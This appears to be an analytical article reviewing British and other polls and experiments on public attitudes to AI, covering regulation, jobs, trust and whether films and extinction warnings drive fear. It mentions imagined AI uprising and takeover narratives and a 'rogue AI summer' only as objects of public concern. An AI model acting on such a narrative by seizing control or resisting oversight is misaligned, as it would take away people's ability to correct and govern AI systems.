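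People did not support every restriction. In 2023, 62% backed a new regulator modelled on the one for medicines, but only 20% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and 42% wanted the government to spend more on such research (Dupont and colleagues). A year later, 17% wanted an immediate ban on new research, while 40% called it a bad idea.

Support for regulation also shrank when the question included a drawback. Public First asked people to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant letting countries like China take the lead. 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development. Yet in a King's College London poll in April 2026, 66% said AI companies should be closely regulated even if it slowed development. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the polls, but more likely people mind slower progress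 less than they mind China getting ahead.

The UK AI Compass, a survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights with data collected by YouGov, produced one of the highest figures for regulation. Its report, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, says that in December 2025, 85% of adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. The options included no obvious answer for people who were satisfied with existing law.

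The report presents this 85% as continuing a rise in the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' figures, and says the demand "is not an artefact of how you ask the question". But those institutes asked a different question, about what would make people more comfortable with AI, so the 85% can't extend their trend. The Compass's results also depended heavily on the subject. The two sides were only seven points apart on whether to share NHS patient data with technology companies.

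The Compass found that 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited, compared with averages of 35% and 14% in the 2019 survey. Much of the difference comes from how the surveys counted answers. The 2019 survey left out everyone near the middle of its scale, whereas the Compass included people who leaned only slightly one way. Among the concerned in the Compass, 55% described themselves as "much more" concerned, which is 38% of the whole sample. The same calculation gives about 6% who were strongly excited. These figures are more comparable with the 2019 averages, and they would suggest a fall in excitement more than a rise in concern. However, the Compass asked about AI's future in general and the 2019 survey asked about eight specific statements, so the comparison can't measure either change.

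The Compass has a stated margin of error of 2.7 points on an effective base of 2,774 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.9 points, and a random sample of about 1,300 would have a margin of 2.7. The organisers interviewed extra people from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies and then gave their answers less weight, which would explain the loss of precision.

People debating AI regulation also often cite polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), but this American organisation appears to have polled only Americans, so its results don't measure British opinion.

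### Fear and jobs

The most recent large study of fear is King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 or over in April 2026. Of those surveyed, 41% said they were afraid of AI, and 48% would rather avoid it. While 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, 39% disagreed. Men were more likely to agree than women (30% against 18%).

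In March 2023, 17% told Public First that they felt scared of AI. Three years later, more than twice that share agreed with a statement about being afraid in the King's survey. Public First had instead asked people to pick their feelings from a range of emotions, and the most popular choice was curiosity, at 46%. As with extinction, the direct question would probably have produced a higher figure even if both surveys had taken place on the same day.

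People have been pessimistic about jobs for longer. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, 64% expected AI to increase unemployment, and 66% did in 2024. In December 2025, the Compass found that 74% expected fewer jobs. The figure in the King's College London study was lower, at 57%, but its question described a more severe outcome, in which AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment. Another 17% expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it destroyed. The 2019 survey provides no baseline for these figures because its Obsolescence statement wasn't only about jobs.

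While 69% of workers were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, only 38% were worried about AI replacing them in their own job, and 55% were not. The 2019 survey found a similar gap between respondents' concern about a narrative and their expectation that it would affect them personally.

Elena Simperl, who directs the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". That is hard to reconcile with the 66% who wanted close regulation even if it slowed development, or with the 65% in the Compass who thought AI was developing too fast. Simperl may mean that people would accept a slowdown without wanting one for its own sake, but the answers to these questions don't show whether that is the case.

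### Trust in government and AI companies

Many people who want AI regulated doubt that the government can do it. In 2023, 68% told YouGov they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. That autumn only 14% had confidence in present and future governments to do so, and Conservative and Labour voters were almost equally doubtful. Even among people optimistic about AI, 58% lacked confidence (YouGov).

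In the Compass, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, 12 points more than in YouGov's 2023 poll. The share expressing some trust was also slightly higher, at 18% compared with 14%. The main difference is that almost everyone in the Compass took a side, while nearly a fifth of YouGov's respondents did not. Perhaps people have since made up their minds, or the Compass did less to encourage "don't know" answers.

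In the Compass sample, 85% wanted stronger laws and 80% did not trust the government to control AI, so at least 65% must have held both views. Several respondents to the 2019 survey had expressed similar doubts about government.

Trust in those companies was low from the start. In October 2023 only 12% trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest, according to ControlAI, and YouGov found at about the same time that 18% expected the companies developing AI to do so responsibly. These questions are mostly about motives. On 25 September 2026 YouGov asked about competence as well, which people might doubt even in a company they think well-meaning. It asked how much confidence people had in AI companies to control their models and prevent their use for hacking confidential data.

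A few days later, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI firms. The firms were still far more popular than tobacco and gambling companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. Despite this distrust, half of Britons used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in late October 2026.

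## Whether stories about AI cause the fear

Polls can show how many Britons worry about AI, but not what causes the worry. Cave and Dihal suspected that stories, in both fiction and the news, were partly to blame. The fullest statement of this view is the 2018 Royal Society report on the four workshops, which more than 150 experts attended.

### The case against extreme stories

The argument is that most people know little about AI, so they form their expectations from the products they have used and the stories they have heard. English-language stories tend towards utopia or disaster for reasons that have little to do with the science. Plots need conflict, and a story set in a perfect world is dull without it. Studios prefer films that resemble past successes, which helps explain why the Terminator series, about killer robots, has run since 1984. News outlets short of time use familiar pictures,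 and many British outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. Politicians may then respond to the public's fears or come to share them.

Not everyone at the workshops thought fear was harmful. Some participants said that fear of nuclear power had encouraged the people working on it to take safety seriously. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) accepts that much popular coverage of AI is sensational, but argues that the public needs evocative stories as a way into such a technical subject.

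The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction. Cave and colleagues add that people in Japan are much more positive about AI as a friend. This fits the idea that stories shape attitudes, but Japan and Britain differ in many other ways, and attitudes may also determine which stories become popular.

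News coverage may not have been mainly gloomy, either. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites an analysis of the *New York Times* and related content that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over the years. British tabloids may have been different. In any case, the workshops collected experts' views of what the stories contained and did not measure how the stories affected audiences.

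### What the 2019 survey could not show

Cave and colleagues reported people's awareness of the narratives separately from their feelings about them. Comparing people who had heard of a narrative such as Uprising with people who hadn't would be a first test of whether stories raise concern. The data should allow this, since the researchers made the same comparison for feeling able to influence AI. But even a clear difference could mean that worried people pay more attention to worrying stories.

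The published figures allow only a cruder check. Across the eight narratives, the correlation between the share of people who had heard of a narrative and the share concerned about it is 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Obsolescence caused the most concern and Ease the least, though they were almost equally well known. A narrative's content evidently affected concern much more than how widely known it was, although hearing a story might still frighten an individual.

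The differences between men and women don't fit a simple version of the theory. More men than women had heard of Uprising, which the researchers suggest may be because science fiction has mostly targeted adolescent boys, but in later British polls women were more worried about AI. Uprising was also better known among people with more education and higher incomes (47% against 39%). This surprised the researchers because tabloids often illustrate AI news with the Terminator.

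Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, about 2% of those who answered the open question. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. The first may have come to mind because its title includes the term they were describing. Cave and colleagues thought 14 was too few to draw valid conclusions and called for research into where people get their ideas about AI. The small number also doesn't show that films don't matter, because respondents were asked what AI is, not where they had learned about it.

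### People who find the films realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. It reports that people who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically were more likely to see AI as an "apocalyptic robot". The gap was small. Of the 455 who found the depictions realistic, 24% said AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the 175 who found them unrealistic. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between these two groups almost one time in five. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005, perhaps because its test included the many respondents who took neither side.

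Even if the link is real, causation could run either way, because someone who already expects machines to take over will find *The Terminator* more realistic. Among respondents who leaned towards optimism or pessimism about AI's future, 83% of those who found the films realistic were optimistic, against 64% of those who found them unrealistic. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world.

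Other studies give mixed results. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, found in an American panel survey that reading or watching technology news predicted changes in support for AI, while science fiction viewing did so only under some conditions. But *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* cites a survey in which people who knew more "bad" fictional robots were more afraid of robots becoming superior to humans.

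Some people attribute their own fear of AI to films. One interviewee in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* said, "Because of sci-fi movies I have a fear of AI, maybe this." The interviewee's uncertainty is reasonable, since people often can't tell where a fear came from.

### The eight narratives in Bologna

In *Minding the gap(s)*, Sartori and Bocca (2022) put reworded versions of the eight narratives to 5,391 students and staff at the University of Bologna. About 77% were under 30, so the results don't represent Italians as a whole. The table combines the figures for men and women, weighted by the number of each, and uses the British survey's names for the narratives.

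| Narrative | Concerned, UK (%) | Concerned, Bologna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 51 | 88 |
| Alienation | 51 | 94 |
| Uprising | 45 | 86 |
| Inhumanity | 38 | 82 |
| Dominance | 34 | 79 |
| Gratification | 30 | 54 |
| Immortality | 21 | 71 |
| Ease | 13 | 23 |

The order is almost the same, except that Gratification and Immortality are swapped. The levels can't be compared, because Sartori and Bocca appear to have counted everyone as either concerned or excited, whereas the British figures leave out the middle of the scale. The similar order suggests that the British press alone did not produce the pattern. It doesn't rule out films as a cause, since Italians watch many of the same ones.

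Computing graduates were almost as likely to be concerned about Uprising (83%) as people with no computing background (88%). If people feared it because films had filled the gaps in their knowledge, the graduates would probably be much less afraid. The difference between the two groups was far larger for Inhumanity (69% against 88%).

There is little else to compare these results with. AI4Europe's *What idea of AI?* reports that surveys at two other institutions, in Sweden and Italy, had problems collecting answers.

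### Experiments with pictures, names and films

Experiments can show the direction of causation because they randomly assign what participants see. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative American survey. Some participants saw menacing AIs from films, others saw virtual assistants or personal robots, and others saw no picture. The pictures made no difference to their opinions, but the text did. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. A newspaper's picture of the Terminator may therefore matter less than the article it illustrates, although one more picture may have little effect on people who have seen the character for decades.

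Frightening names may not matter much either. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that support for a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons was the same whether or not the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear, not creating one.

A whole film is a stronger test than a picture or a name. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots than people who watched a different film. Those with a clearer understanding also tended to have a stronger mental link between the robots and themselves. The film seems to have made robots less alien, though a film about a murderous robot might not have the same effect.

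### Experiments with warnings about extinction

Non-fiction warnings have clearer effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both effects are small, about 6% or 7% of the scale's range.

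Both figures come from samples that included only Americans. Only the second experiment included Britons, who made up 1,500 of its 3,000 participants. The article gives no separate results for them, so it doesn't show how much such headlines frighten people in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from existing problems, as the Royal Society report had feared. They found no consistent sign that it does, and participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes whatever they had read. The strongest hint of distraction came from the half-British experiment, where the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. *Anthropomorphism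 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that extinction talk could still divert funding or regulators' attention, even if it does not change what individuals worry about.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, tested real news articles and videos. In December 2022 it asked 500 Americans and Dutch people to estimate the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century, showed them one item and asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a second test, on 350 Americans in April 2023, average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10, depending on the item.

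Neither test had a control group. Someone who answers a question, reads an article about AI extinction and then sees the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

Johanna, an Oxford master's student, ran an experiment on 1,200 Americans that included a control group. About 2% of those who read nothing called the risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read a frightening article. If the experiment's four groups were of equal size, that gap is about twice its margin of error. A hopeful article about the same dangers raised readers' sense of risk less, but it increased support for regulation at least as much. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

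Extinction may also be a poor subject for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective.

Nobody knows how long the effects of these warnings last, because none of the experiments reports a follow-up. The Existential Risk Observatory says about half of such an effect tends to persist, but it takes this figure from earlier research and did not check it. YouGov's British polling gives a small clue, since its results barely changed between May and November 2023 despite a summer of headlines about extinction. Either the effects faded, or the headlines had already reached most of the people they could persuade.

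*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book predicting human extinction. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. But the attendees had chosen to come, and were already far more worried than the public.

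### ChatGPT, warnings and real events

The Terminator was almost 40 years old when the share of Britons naming AI as a likely cause of extinction jumped in 2023. A story that old may help explain why people fear machines, but not why so many more did that year. Perhaps ChatGPT made the story seem more plausible.

New warnings also appeared, including a May 2023 statement by leading AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. ChatGPT's release and many of the warnings came between YouGov's two polls, so comparing the polls can't separate their effects. The government's tracker has the same problem.

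The Existential Risk Observatory has slightly more precise American data. It asked people to name likely causes of extinction before showing them any articles. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, before the May statement. The Observatory suggests that media coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise. But only the first sample included Dutch people, and by April warnings of extinction were already appearing in *Time* and on Fox News.

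*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and that this led to more concern about existential risk. If so, ChatGPT partly caused the warnings, and treating the two as rival causes makes little sense. Neither explains why support for government contingency plans was already rising before ChatGPT existed.

People may also be reacting to harm that AI has already done. Airlie Hilliard and co-authors argue that fears of "robots taking over" can come from real cases in which organisations used AI without proper safeguards. The harms that Britons most often name to the ONS, such as fake news, are closer to these real cases than to film plots.

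Nader and colleagues found that Americans who were more familiar with AI tended to be more optimistic about it, and suggest that everyday use makes it less mysterious. In Britain, however, worry has risen since ChatGPT appeared, although half the population now uses AI every week. Users may still be calmer than non-users, but if so, this hasn't stopped the overall rise.

The influence of events is hard to separate from that of stories because most people learn about events from the news. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* attributes the latest American increase to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer", "paired with much media attention". To separate these influences in Britain, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly about what they had read, watched and used, and what they feared. Nobody seems to have done so yet.
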